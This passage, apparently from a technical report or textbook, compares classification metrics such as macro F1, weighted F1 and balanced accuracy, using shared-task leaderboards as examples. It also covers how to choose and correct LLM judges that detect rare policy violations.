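| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.926 |
| One flag | 1 | 1 | 0.951 | 0.507 | 0.670 | 0.928 |
| Noisy | 100 | 20 | 0.890 | 0.604 | 0.618 | 0.907 |
| Cautious | 20 | 20 | 0.970 | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.964 |
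| Thorough | 90 | 40 | 0.940 | 0.770 | 0.787 | 0.948 |

The noisy model finds 20 of the 50 rare cases, and the one-flag model finds one. The noisy model scores higher on macro F1 (0.604 against 0.507) but lower on the F1 of averages (0.618 against 0.670). A single correct flag adds 0.02 to macro F1 and 0.18 to the F1 of averages.

### How far apart the two can be

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the F1 of averages is never the lower of the two. They show that it exceeds macro F1 by

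Σ (P_x R_y − P_y R_x)² / ((P_x + R_x)(P_y + R_y)), divided by n Σ (P_x + R_x),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of classes x and y. Every term is a square divided by a positive number, so the gap cannot be negative. It is large when some classes have high precision and low recall and others the reverse. In the limit it reaches 0.5 for an even number of classes and slightly less for an odd number (0.444 for three).

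One of their examples comes close to this limit. A classifier correctly labels 100 cases from each of two classes and makes 10,000 errors, all of them assigning cases of one class to the other. Its accuracy is 2 percent and its macro F1 is 0.02, but its F1 of averages is 0.505. If the 10,000 errors were split evenly between the two directions, both F1 scores would be 0.02.

Opitz and Burst also simulated 1,000 test sets of 1,000 cases each, with 95 percent of cases in one class on average, and predicted each label by tossing a fair coin. The F1 of averages reached at most about 0.56 and macro F1 at most about 0.41, and the typical gap was 0.13. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.69, so they often ranked two of these random classifiers in opposite orders. With mildly uneven classes and classifiers better than chance, the gap was at most about 0.02. The choice of formula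 therefore matters most for very uneven classes and lopsided classifiers, and organisers tend to choose macro F1 when classes are uneven.

The effects are smaller in real rankings. In SemEval's 2017 task on the sentiment of tweets, the organisers ranked teams by mean recall and named two joint winners. One of them found 87.8 percent of the tweets in one class but only 51.4 percent in another. The fifth-placed team's recalls were more even, between 64.0 and 69.8 percent. Opitz calculated that this winner and the fifth-placed team tie on macro F1 at 66.0, but that the winner leads by 67.8 to 66.1 on the F1 of averages.

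In a 2026 SemEval task, teams sorted politicians' answers into clear replies, clear non-replies and ambivalent ones. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports the precision and recall of one team's two-stage system on 308 development cases. Calculated from these figures, macro F1 rose from 0.794 to 0.810 when the second stage was added, while the F1 of averages rose only from 0.804 to 0.811. Differences this small can affect rankings, since the teams in fourth to tenth place on the final leaderboard were within 0.03 of each other.

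A team can also tune its system for the wrong formula. Opitz cites a team in a 2023 SemEval task that did not know, while training and validating its model, that the organisers used the F1 of averages.

### Which formula the 2026 tasks use

*StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026), on posts about Israel and Palestine, defines macro F1 as the unweighted mean of the class F1 scores. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a participant's paper on a task about polarised posts, defines it the same way, with a separate score for each language.

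The PsyDefDetect overview names macro F1 without giving a formula, but its leaderboard shows that the metric is the mean of the class F1 scores. The alternative, the F1 of averages, is the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall, so it must lie between them. The third-placed team's macro F1 of 0.396 is below both its mean precision of 0.426 and its mean recall of 0.409. Recalculating the leaderboard with the F1 of averages leaves the top six teams in place, swaps the seventh and eighth, and moves the fifteenth up to eleventh.

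Readers can run the same check on any results table that includes macro-averaged precision, macro-averaged recall and macro F1. Touché (2026), a series of shared tasks on argumentation, reports all three for fallacy detection.

Other organisers prefer micro F1. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026) reports it for ELCardioCC, a task in this biomedical challenge. The best system had a precision of 0.883, a recall of 0.851 and a micro F1 of 0.867. Precision and recall differ, so the cases did not all have exactly one label and one prediction, and micro F1 is not the same as accuracy here.

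### What macro F1 rewards

Macro F1 gives every class the same weight, no matter how few cases it has. In the three-class example of Baygin and colleagues, the classes have 800, 150 and 50 cases and F1 scores of 0.944, 0.733 and 0.444. Accuracy is 0.890, but macro F1 is 0.707, because the class with 50 cases counts for a third of the score.

It also favours a classifier that predicts the classes in roughly their true proportions. Suppose a classifier ignores the text and assigns class i at random with probability z_i, and let p_i be the true share of that class. On a large test set the class's F1 is then about 2p_i z_i / (p_i + z_i). Opitz shows that the mean of these scores is highest when every z_i equals p_i, and that this highest value is 1/n. On a test set with a 95/5 split, a fair coin gets a macro F1 of 0.37 and always choosing the common class gets 0.49. Guessing "rare" one time in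 twenty gets 0.50. (Balanced accuracy would give all three 0.50.)

Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026), in *StanceEval 2026*, describe a shared task in which teams had to decide whether an Arabic tweet was for a topic, against it or neither. The organisers had published how many test tweets belonged to each class. On two topics absent from the training data, one team used an algorithm that fitted its predictions to those totals, and it came fourth of 13. This is legitimate in a competition whose rules allow it, but an operator classifying new messages has no such totals, so part of the team's score may not carry over to actual use.

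Macro F1 does not distinguish between a class's false positives and its false negatives, because the F1 formula contains only their sum. The cautious and thorough models in the table above have the same F1 of 0.571 on the rare class, although the cautious one finds 20 of the 50 rare cases with no false alarms and the thorough one finds 40 with 50 false alarms. Their macro F1 scores are nearly equal, at 0.778 and 0.770, but few people would consider the models interchangeable. If the rare cases are threats of violence, a moderator will want the thorough model, but if each flag suspends an account without review, the moderator will want the cautious one. The F1 of averages does change with the split, but it always favours errors that are mostly of one kind, regardless of which kind is worse in practice.

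### How one rare class can decide a ranking

The rarest category in PsyDefDetect, messages that give too little information to classify, has 35 examples in the whole collection. The published accuracies fit a test set of 472 messages, which would contain about seven of them. Several teams found none and so had an F1 of 0 for this category. Finding one of the seven, with no false positives, would raise that F1 to 2/8 = 0.25. The official score averages F1 over eight categories (it leaves out messages without any defence), so finding that one message would add 0.031 to macro F1 but only 0.002 to accuracy. The gain in macro F1 is more than twice the gap between first and second place, which was 0.0145.

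Seven cases are too few to tell which of two systems recognises such messages better. A ranking by macro F1 can therefore depend heavily on chance in the smallest class, even if the whole test set looks large enough.

Organisers sometimes leave a class out of the average, which can also decide the winner. *StanceEval 2026* ranked teams by the mean F1 of the "for" and "against" classes. One part of the task had 352 tweets about women driving, and 34 of them expressed no clear stance. The table lists the top two teams. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

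| Team | Mean F1, two classes (official) | Mean F1, all three classes | Accuracy | F1, no stance | No-stance tweets found, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLShen | 0.8994 | 0.6646 | 0.8580 | 0.195 | 4 |
| ZHR | 0.8960 | 0.6862 | 0.8551 | 0.267 | 6 |

If the average had included all three classes, ZHR would have won and JLShen would have been fourth among the official top five. Most of that difference comes from finding two more no-stance tweets out of 352. Ranking by accuracy would have kept JLShen first by one tweet.

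Both teams did poorly on the no-stance class. Always answering "no stance" would give an F1 of 0.176 on that class, and the winner scored barely above that. Albalawi and colleagues say this is partly because the official score gave teams a reason to tune their systems towards predicting a stance. Systems often labelled news headlines and factual reports "for" or "against". The official score does penalise these errors as false positives for one of the two stance classes, but the 34 no-stance tweets are few beside the 318 with a stance. The organisers base their explanation on reading system outputs, not on a controlled comparison.

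### Classes that are absent or never predicted

If a classifier never predicts a class that occurs in the test set, the class's F1 is 0, so macro F1 is unambiguous. The class's precision is undefined, however, so the F1 of averages depends on the value chosen for it. With the usual value of 0, the constant model in the table above scores 0.487. The Python library scikit-learn also lets users set the value to 1, which raises the score to 0.661.

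If a class is missing from both the labels and the predictions, its F1 is 0/0, which is undefined. Baygin and colleagues used scikit-learn to score the same predictions two ways, with one of three classes absent. Macro F1 was 0.667 when scikit-learn inferred the list of classes from the data, but 0.444 when they gave it the full list, because it then averaged in a zero for the absent class.

If the scoring software infers the list of classes from the labels and predictions, a single error can sharply lower a team's macro F1. Suppose a team scores 0.667 over two classes, and then wrongly assigns one case to a third class that is absent from the test set. The software now averages over three classes, and the third has an F1 of 0, so the score drops to 0.444 or a little less. The score of another team that avoided this error on the same test set is still averaged over two classes. Organisers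 can prevent this by fixing the list in advance and leaving out any class that has no test cases.

Shared tasks also need a rule for missing predictions, because if organisers dropped those cases, a team could raise its score by leaving the hard ones blank. Touché counted missing or invalid predictions as incorrect and published how many there were for each entry.

### Weighted F1

Weighting each class's F1 by class size stops a handful of cases from deciding a ranking, but it restores the majority class's influence. In Baygin and colleagues' three-class example, weighted F1 is 0.888, close to the accuracy of 0.890. If the F1 for the smallest class dropped to zero and the other two stayed the same, macro F1 would fall by 0.148 and weighted F1 by 0.022.

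In the table of five models, the constant model has a higher weighted F1 (0.926) than the noisy model that finds 20 of the 50 rare cases (0.907). The constant model also has higher accuracy, but its macro F1 is lower.

Weighted F1 can also rise when a classifier makes an additional error, a defect that accuracy and macro F1 lack. Suppose a classifier gets all 100 cases of class A right and wrongly puts all 900 cases of class B into class C. Its weighted F1 is 0.1. If we add one more case of class A, which it also puts into C, the F1 of class A drops from 1 to 0.995, but its weight grows from 100/1,000 to 101/1,001, and weighted F1 rises to 0.1004. The effect is tiny and arises here only because the classifier is so bad. But Opitz could find no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, which is easier to interpret and nearly as dependent on the majority class.

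### When macro F1 suits the purpose

Macro F1 is a reasonable choice if every class matters equally and the test set has about the same mix of classes as the classifier will meet in use. It is also convenient when the rare class is not known in advance. In the SemEval task on polarisation, the share of polarised posts in the training and development data ranged from 10.75 percent in one language to 90.79 percent in another (*YEZE at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, 2026).

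*MKJ at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) reports one system's results for 22 languages. The F1 for non-polarised posts in this table is calculated from the other two F1 columns.

| Language | Accuracy | F1, polarised | F1, non-polarised | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 0.927 | 0.961 | 0.461 | 0.711 |
| Hausa | 0.931 | 0.672 | 0.962 | 0.817 |

The system's accuracy is almost the same in Khmer and Hausa, but its F1 for polarised posts is much higher in Khmer. The Khmer scores imply that around nine in ten of the Khmer test posts were polarised, so a classifier that labelled every post "polarised" would get an F1 of about 0.95. Macro F1 gives the two classes equal weight, and by that measure the system did better in Hausa.

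The choice between accuracy and macro F1 matters less when the classes are nearly equal in size. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a test of speech understanding in Southeast Asian languages, measures label balance by entropy, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even. One task scored 0.978, so accuracy and macro F1 were expected to be nearly equivalent there. The benchmark kept accuracy, as scored by a judge, because string matching is unreliable. The two scores agree this closely only if the classifier also spreads its predictions evenly. On two classes of equal size, a classifier that always predicts the same class has an accuracy of 0.5 and a macro F1 of 0.33.

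Macro F1 is a poor choice if one class matters more than the others, for example when a team only wants to find dissatisfied users. The F1 of that class is a more direct measure, and its precision and recall are better still. Macro F1 is also unreliable if some class has only a few test cases. In that case, Opitz's advice to report more than one score, and to name several winners when there is no strong argument for any single score, is better than ranking systems to four decimals.

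Feedback labels often fail the condition about the mix of classes, because what a system displays affects how many of the labels are negative. The classifier of 1,000 replies that catches 80 percent of dissatisfied users and wrongly flags 10 percent of satisfied ones has a macro F1 of 0.765 when 100 users are dissatisfied. If a change in what the system shows raises that number to 500 and the classifier's error rates stay the same, its macro F1 rises to 0.850.

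## Choosing an automatic judge for rare policy violations

To find out whether its new chatbot breaks content policy more often than the old one, a company has to check thousands of replies from each. It usually leaves this to a judge, a program (often a language model) that labels each reply as a violation or not. The share of replies the judge flags is the company's estimate of the chatbot's violation rate. To choose between candidate judges, the company runs them on a golden set, a collection of replies that people have already labelled. Violations are rare in most golden sets because they are expensive to collect, so the choice of score can determine which judge the company picks.

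*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that the company should pick the judge with the highest balanced accuracy. Its main example compares two judges on a golden set of 1,000 replies, 83 of them violations. Judge A found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B found 47 and raised 69. Meta has not released the replies, but these counts are enough to recompute every score. The last column adds a constant judge for comparison.

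| Score | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 847/1,000 = 0.847 | 895/1,000 = 0.895 | 0.917 |
| Precision | 63/196 = 0.321 | 47/116 = 0.405 | undefined |
| Recall | 63/83 = 0.759 | 47/83 = 0.566 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 133/917 = 0.145 | 69/917 = 0.075 | 0 |
| F1, violations | 126/279 = 0.452 | 94/199 = 0.472 | 0 |
| F1, other replies | 1,568/1,721 = 0.911 | 1,696/1,801 = 0.942 | 0.957 |
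| Macro F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 | 0.478 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.500 |

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that the judge flags. Judge B has the higher accuracy, F1 and macro F1, and judge A has the higher balanced accuracy. Accuracy is not useful here because the constant judge scores higher than both. The gap in F1 is small, and A would have had the higher F1 if it had found four more violations with the same number of false alarms.

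### How a judge shrinks a difference

The case for balanced accuracy starts from what happens to a violation rate when an imperfect judge measures it. Let x be the true rate, t the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share t of the violations and a share f of everything else, so the measured rate is

y = tx + f(1 − x) = f + (t − f)x.

If two chatbots differ by Δx in their true rates, the measured rates differ by

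Δy = (t − f)Δx.

The factor t − f is Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags violations and acceptable replies at the same rate. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two always rank judges in the same order. J is 0.614 for judge A and 0.491 for judge B.

Suppose the old chatbot breaks policy in 8 percent of its replies and the new one in 4 percent (invented rates). Judge A would flag about 19.4 percent of the old chatbot's replies and 17.0 percent of the new one's, and judge B would flag about 11.5 and 9.5 percent. The true gap of 4 points shrinks to 2.5 points with A and 2.0 points with B.

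Another advantage of balanced accuracy is that it stays the same when only the proportion of violations in the golden set changes, whereas the judge with the highest F1 can change.

### The noise that J leaves out

A larger measured difference is easier to detect only if the measurement is equally noisy, and judge A's is noisier because it flags more replies. The standard error of a measured rate y on n replies is √(y(1 − y)/n), which grows as y approaches one half. What decides whether a judge can tell two chatbots apart is therefore roughly

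J / √(y(1 − y)).

The same quantities appear in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), where the first term of the variance formula for a corrected rate is y(1 − y)/n divided by J².

In the example with rates of 8 and 4 percent, the larger noise cancels A's advantage. With 2,000 replies from each chatbot, the measured gap is 2.0 standard errors with either judge. The two judges are equally good when the true rates are around 7 percent, and B is slightly better below that. To reach the same certainty, A would need about 9 percent more replies than B at rates near 2 percent, and B would need about 14 percent more than A at rates near 20 percent.

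Collot and colleagues' second example is worse for their recommendation. The golden set has 200 violations among 1,000 replies. A bold judge finds 50 of them with 20 false alarms (J = 0.225), and a cautious judge finds 40 with none (J = 0.200). They call the bold judge better because its balanced accuracy is higher, 0.61 against 0.60. But the cautious judge produces much less noise. If two chatbots had violation rates of 15 and 25 percent and each judge read 1,000 replies from each chatbot, the gap between the chatbots' measured rates would be 2.3 standard errors with the cautious judge and 2.0 with the bold one. By Collot and colleagues' own standard, the cautious judge is the better choice.

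So J is a good first screen, and it is enough to choose between judges when one is far ahead. When two judges are close, it is worth computing the ratio above at the violation rate the company expects, which takes only the confusion matrices.

A company may also want to estimate the violation rate. Judge A flags 19.6 percent of the golden set and B flags 11.6 percent, but the true rate is 8.3 percent. Rearranging the first equation gives a correction, x = (y − f)/J, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It removes the bias but depends on estimates of f and J from the golden set. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty in those estimates alone leaves a 95 percent margin of about 3.6 points with A and 3.7 with B, however many replies the judge reads. Having people label 1,000 of the chatbot's replies would give a margin of about 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues found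 a similar pattern when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of replies. None of the judges' corrected estimates had a lower variance than direct human evaluation with the same number of labels, although one judge did better on an easier benchmark.

### Judges that are harder on one model

The derivation also assumes that t and f are the same for both chatbots. Collot and colleagues list this as a limitation, since judges may favour replies from related models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the assumption on exam questions with known answers. When Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were correct, its J was 0.094 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.382 for answers from Qwen 2.5.

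Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, because the correction divides by J and so magnifies any mismatch in those rates. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap, at 14.9 points. In mathematics, where the two values of J were closer (0.397 and 0.516), the raw labels still put Gemma 4.6 points behind, although the models were practically tied.

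A golden set that pools replies from several models can hide this problem, because it yields only one J. A company can check by computing J separately for each model, which requires enough labelled violations from each.

### The simulation of 100,000 scenarios

Collot and colleagues also tested their recommendation by simulation. In each scenario they drew five chatbots, with violation rates spread evenly between 1 and 50 percent, and three judges, with recall and false-positive rate each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each judge labelled 200 replies per chatbot, and its ranking accuracy was the share of the ten pairs of chatbots that it put in the right order. A simulated golden set of 800 replies then gave each judge its scores. (The paper's appendix gives 2,000 replies for both numbers and attributes the same results to them.)

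| Score used to pick the judge | Picked the best of three | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

With ten pairs, a loss of 0.094 means nearly one more pair in the wrong order. Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when Collot and colleagues varied the size of the golden set and the share of violations in it. The benefit of a larger golden set levelled off at about 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

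The simulation's weak point is its sample of judges. If recall and false-positive rate are independent and uniform, half of all judges have a negative J, meaning they flag acceptable replies at a higher rate than violations. The average judge flags half of all acceptable replies. Only about 13 percent of the simulated judges have a J at least as high as that of judge B, the weaker of the two judges in Meta's example.

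Real judges' recall and false-positive rates don't look like uniform draws between 0 and 1. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, with a recall of 0.871 and a false-positive rate of 0.032. Uniform draws would match or beat both rates about once in 240 times. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), however, a judge that monitored transaction agents in production caught only about one in five defect patterns. Nobody had measured its false-positive rate. Recall could therefore plausibly vary widely, but a company is unlikely to shortlist a judge that flags most acceptable replies.

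These implausible judges probably inflate the lead of balanced accuracy over F1. On a golden set with 25 percent violations, a judge that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.40. A judge with a recall of 0.25 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 gets 0.38, even though only this second judge can tell chatbots apart. Uniform draws produce many judges that flag nearly everything, and selecting by F1 will sometimes pick one.

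The chatbots also differ from the case that matters here, in which violations are rare. Only about 12 percent of them have a violation rate below 7 percent, where judge B is at least as good as judge A. In the variations they report, Collot and colleagues change the golden set and the number of replies, but not the range of violation rates. A more convincing simulation would draw judges from measured error rates and keep the violation rates low. It might well still favour balanced accuracy, but it is hard to guess by how much.

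### A team that reads every flag

Suppose the judge sends suspected violations to human reviewers. Judge A finds 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms. If a missed violation is as bad as r false alarms, the total harm on the golden set, measured in false alarms, is 133 + 20r for A and 69 + 36r for B. These are equal at r = 4, so the team should choose A only if a miss is worse than four false alarms.

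By the same arithmetic, neither judge is worth using when r is below 1.5, where flagging nothing is better than using B, or above 39, where reading all 1,000 replies is better than using A. A team that removes spam may well have an r below 4, and a team that looks for threats of violence probably has an r far above 4.

Each score in the first table has a value of r built into it. A flags 80 more replies than B, and 16 of those 80 are violations. For each score, the table below gives how many of the 80 would have to be violations for A to score higher than B, and the break-even value of r that this implies.

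| Score | Needed, of 80 extra flags | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41 | 1 |
| Macro F1 | 23 | 2.6 |
| F1, violations | 19 | 3.2 |
| Balanced accuracy | 7 | 11.0 |

Balanced accuracy favours A because one miss lowers it by 1/(2 × 83) and one false alarm by only 1/(2 × 917), a ratio of about 11 to 1. This ratio comes from the class sizes, not from a judgement about harm. If the golden set had 10 violations in 1,000 replies, the ratio would be 99 to 1.

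The comparison changes if reviewers' time is fixed. Suppose the team can read only 116 flagged replies per 1,000. Judge B flags exactly that many, and 47 of them are violations, while a random 116 of judge A's 196 flags would contain about 37. If a judge also scored each reply, the team could read the most suspicious ones first, but many judges return only a label.

### F1 at another prevalence

The preference for B under F1 also depends on the mix of the golden set. Let π be the prevalence of violations among N replies. Then TP = πtN, FP = (1 − π)fN and FN = π(1 − t)N, and the formula for F1 becomes

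F1 = 2πt / (π(1 + t) + (1 − π)f).

Dividing through by π leaves 2t / (1 + t + kf), where k = (1 − π)/π is the number of acceptable replies per violation. Setting the two judges' scores equal gives

k = (t_A − t_B) / (t_B f_A − t_A f_B) = 0.1928 / 0.0250 = 7.7,

which is a prevalence of about 11.5 percent. Below it B has the higher F1, and above it A does. The golden set has 8.3 percent.

| Prevalence | F1, judge A | F1, judge B | Break-even cost of a miss, in false alarms |
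|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.094 | 0.126 | 35.8 |
| 5% | 0.336 | 0.378 | 6.9 |
| 8.3% | 0.452 | 0.472 | 4.0 |
| 11.5% | 0.528 | 0.528 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 0.649 | 0.607 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.797 | 0.690 | 0.4 |

The judges are the same in every row, so their balanced accuracies stay at 0.807 and 0.746 and don't reflect how much the results change for the review team. At a prevalence of 1 percent, A finds about two more violations than B per 1,000 replies but raises 69 more false alarms, so A is the better choice only if one missed violation is worse than about 36 false alarms.

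Baygin and colleagues show that a single classifier's F1 can fall from 0.842 to 0.016 as prevalence falls from 50 percent to 0.1 percent, even with recall fixed at 0.8 and the false-positive rate at 0.1. Prevalence can also change which classifier has the highest F1. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, point out that a researcher could exploit this by choosing a prevalence at which a favoured classifier ranks first. They recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value.

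They also advise against discarding test cases to match the prevalence expected in use. It is better to keep all the labels, estimate recall and the false-positive rate as precisely as possible, and calculate the other metrics from those rates and the expected prevalence. A precise false-positive rate matters most when violations are very rare. The cautious judge in Meta's second example had a precision of 1.00, with no false alarms on 800 acceptable replies. Its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.37 percent (the 95 percent upper limit). If one reply in 1,000 were a violation, the judge's precision could then be as low as 5 percent.

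*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured one detector's precision on three pools of data. It was 1.00 where every case was positive, 0.91 where 82 percent were and 0.183 where 10.5 percent were. For the third pool, a calculation from prevalence, recall and the false-positive rate gave 0.177, close to the measured value, whereas averaging the precision on the first two pools would have predicted 0.955.

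### F1 at a reference prevalence

To compare F1 scores from test sets with different mixes, one can recalculate them all at the same prevalence. Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by weighting the false positives. If the test set has prevalence π and the chosen reference is π₀, the weight is

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)),

and the adjusted score is

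F1 at π₀ = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN).

With π = 0.083 and π₀ = 0.20, w is 0.362. Judge A's 133 false alarms count as 48.2, and its F1 becomes 126/(126 + 48.2 + 20) = 0.649. Judge B's F1 becomes 94/(94 + 25.0 + 36) = 0.607. Both match the 20 percent row above. On a set of credit card transactions, of which 0.17 percent were fraudulent, the weighted calculation came very close to the average over 1,000 random subsamples with the desired mix, and it needs only one pass.

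Siblini and colleagues suggest this adjustment for monitoring a classifier over time, when the share of fraud may vary tenfold from one day to the next. If the ordinary F1 falls and the adjusted F1 does not, the classifier is probably as good as before and there is less fraud. To forecast performance in use, they recommend setting π₀ to the lowest prevalence the operator expects.

The choice of π₀ can also change the winner, as they warn. Judge B wins at any π₀ below 11.5 percent and judge A at any above it, so a seemingly neutral default of 50 percent would favour A. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the adjusted F1 to match features inside a language model with the topic tags of forum posts, because some tags are much more common than others. They settled on a π₀ of 0.001 by trial and found their results particularly sensitive to this choice. For a judge of policy violations,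 the violation rate in the replies it will read is a better guide to π₀.

The adjustment corrects only for prevalence. It assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in the new mix, but they may not, as ASAP's failure on GPT-4's replies showed.

### The threshold that maximises F1

When a judge returns a probability, many operators choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if the probabilities are accurate, this threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

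To see why, start from the current flags, with F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), and flag one more reply that is a violation with probability s. On average the numerator grows by 2s. The denominator equals the number of flags plus the number of violations, so it grows by 1. The ratio rises only if 2s is larger than the current F1, which means s > F1/2. The operator should therefore keep adding replies, most suspicious first, until their probability falls to half the F1. (The same rule explains the 19 extra flags in the table of implied costs, since half of judge B's F1 is 0.236, and 0.236 × 80 = 18.9.)

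The threshold is therefore never above 0.5, and it is lower for a worse judge. If the best F1 is 0.9, the threshold is 0.45, and a miss counts 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. If the best F1 is 0.47, the threshold is about 0.24, and a miss counts 3.3 times as much as a false alarm, even though a violation does the same harm in both cases.

Whether a reply gets flagged can depend on the other replies in its batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with probability 0.1 is flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. It is not flagged if all the others are at 0.5, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3.

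In the extreme case, a judge has learned nothing and gives every reply the same probability. Its expected F1 is then highest when it flags everything, as the earlier comparison of rules that ignore the dialogue implied. Lipton and colleagues warn that this can happen unnoticed when a system assigns many labels at once. In their example, a system tags medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If it has lost the information it needs to recognise some rare terms, tuning each threshold for macro F1 leads it to assign those terms very often. A judge that checks replies against dozens of separate policy rules could fail in the same way on the rarest rule and flood reviewers with false alarms.

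Tuning for F1 can also lead to large losses from errors. In a simulated example by Baygin and colleagues, 10 percent of cases are positive and a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms. They chose thresholds on one set of 2,000 cases and tested them on another.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Threshold | Recall | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 0.780 | 0.738 | 473.5 |
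| Default | 0.500 | 0.820 | 0.695 | 414.0 |
| Highest J | 0.415 | 0.890 | 0.643 | 308.0 |
| Lowest cost | 0.353 | 0.920 | 0.591 | 279.5 |
| Recall of at least 0.95 | 0.280 | 0.950 | 0.515 | 274.0 |

The total weighted error falls as F1 falls. When a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, choosing the highest Youden's J works better than choosing the highest F1, because at this prevalence J gives a miss the weight of nine false alarms.

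### Scores tied to costs

If every score already weights misses against false alarms, a developer might as well state the weights openly, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They give a false alarm a weight of c and a miss a weight of 1 − c, then average this loss over all cases. Accuracy is 1 minus twice the average loss at c = 1/2, so it is the right score only if both errors are equally bad. Judges A and B tie at c = 0.2, where a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, the same ratio as before.

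Flores and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to identify which measures researchers reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Accuracy was the most common measure for two-class problems at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. At CHIL the most common was the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. Fewer than 15 percent used a score such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The error bars in their chart reflect the number of papers but not any mistakes the language model made in reading them, though the gaps are wide enough that this probably does not matter much.

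Flores and colleagues sort the alternatives by two properties of the decision. One is whether each case can be decided on its own or the operator has a fixed number of places, as with the team that can read only 116 replies. The other is whether the operator knows the cost ratio. For separate decisions with a known ratio, they recommend the average cost itself or net benefit, a rescaled version of it that doctors use:

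net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × c/(1 − c).

At c = 0.2, this is 0.063 − 0.133/4 = 0.030 for judge A and 0.047 − 0.069/4 = 0.030 for judge B. It is 0 for a judge that never flags.

Few teams can say exactly how many false alarms a miss is worth. The Brier score is useful in that case because it equals the average loss when c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the operator sets the threshold at c. Medical statisticians had criticised it because that average includes ratios no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues therefore derive a version that averages only over a plausible range, from a to b. It raises predicted probabilities below a to a and lowers those above b to b, computes the Brier score, subtracts the score that the true outcomes would get after the same adjustment, and divides by b − a.

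Restricting the Brier score to a range of thresholds can change which model scores best. Guidelines on offering the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer put the threshold at a risk of between 1.66 and 3 percent. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models on data from a screening programme. One model, which they had tuned for a threshold of 2 percent, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Within the range from 1.66 to 3 percent, the same model had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

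Judges that return only labels are even simpler to choose between. A team that knows only that a miss is as bad as 5 to 20 false alarms can choose judge A if about 8 percent of the replies it will check are violations. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the same team should choose B, because the break-even point rises to 36 false alarms per miss. The framework of Flores and colleagues assumes prevalence is the same in testing and use, so the team has to make this adjustment itself.

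Cost also affects whether to use a judge at all. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, observe that there is no agreed threshold for deciding whether an F1 of, say, 0.6 is sufficient. Their test compares the judge with at least three human annotators on 50 to 100 cases. It leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the others about as often as the omitted annotator does, with an allowance, ε, because the judge is cheaper than a person. The judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators. At least one language model passed on nine of their ten datasets.

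The basic test is too easy when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 8.3 percent, a random sample of 100 replies contains about eight violations. A judge that never flags anything would match the annotators on the other 92, and it could pass with an allowance of 0.15 or more. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for imbalanced labels, which a team screening for violations would need.

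## Short videos: the same models tested under different display rules

The developers of a video app normally can't compare a model's score on the clips that the app showed with its score on the rest. *KuaiRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides a dataset that makes this comparison possible. It covers 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou and 3,327 videos, and 99.6 percent of the possible user-video pairs have a label. The other pairs lack labels because some users had blocked certain video creators.

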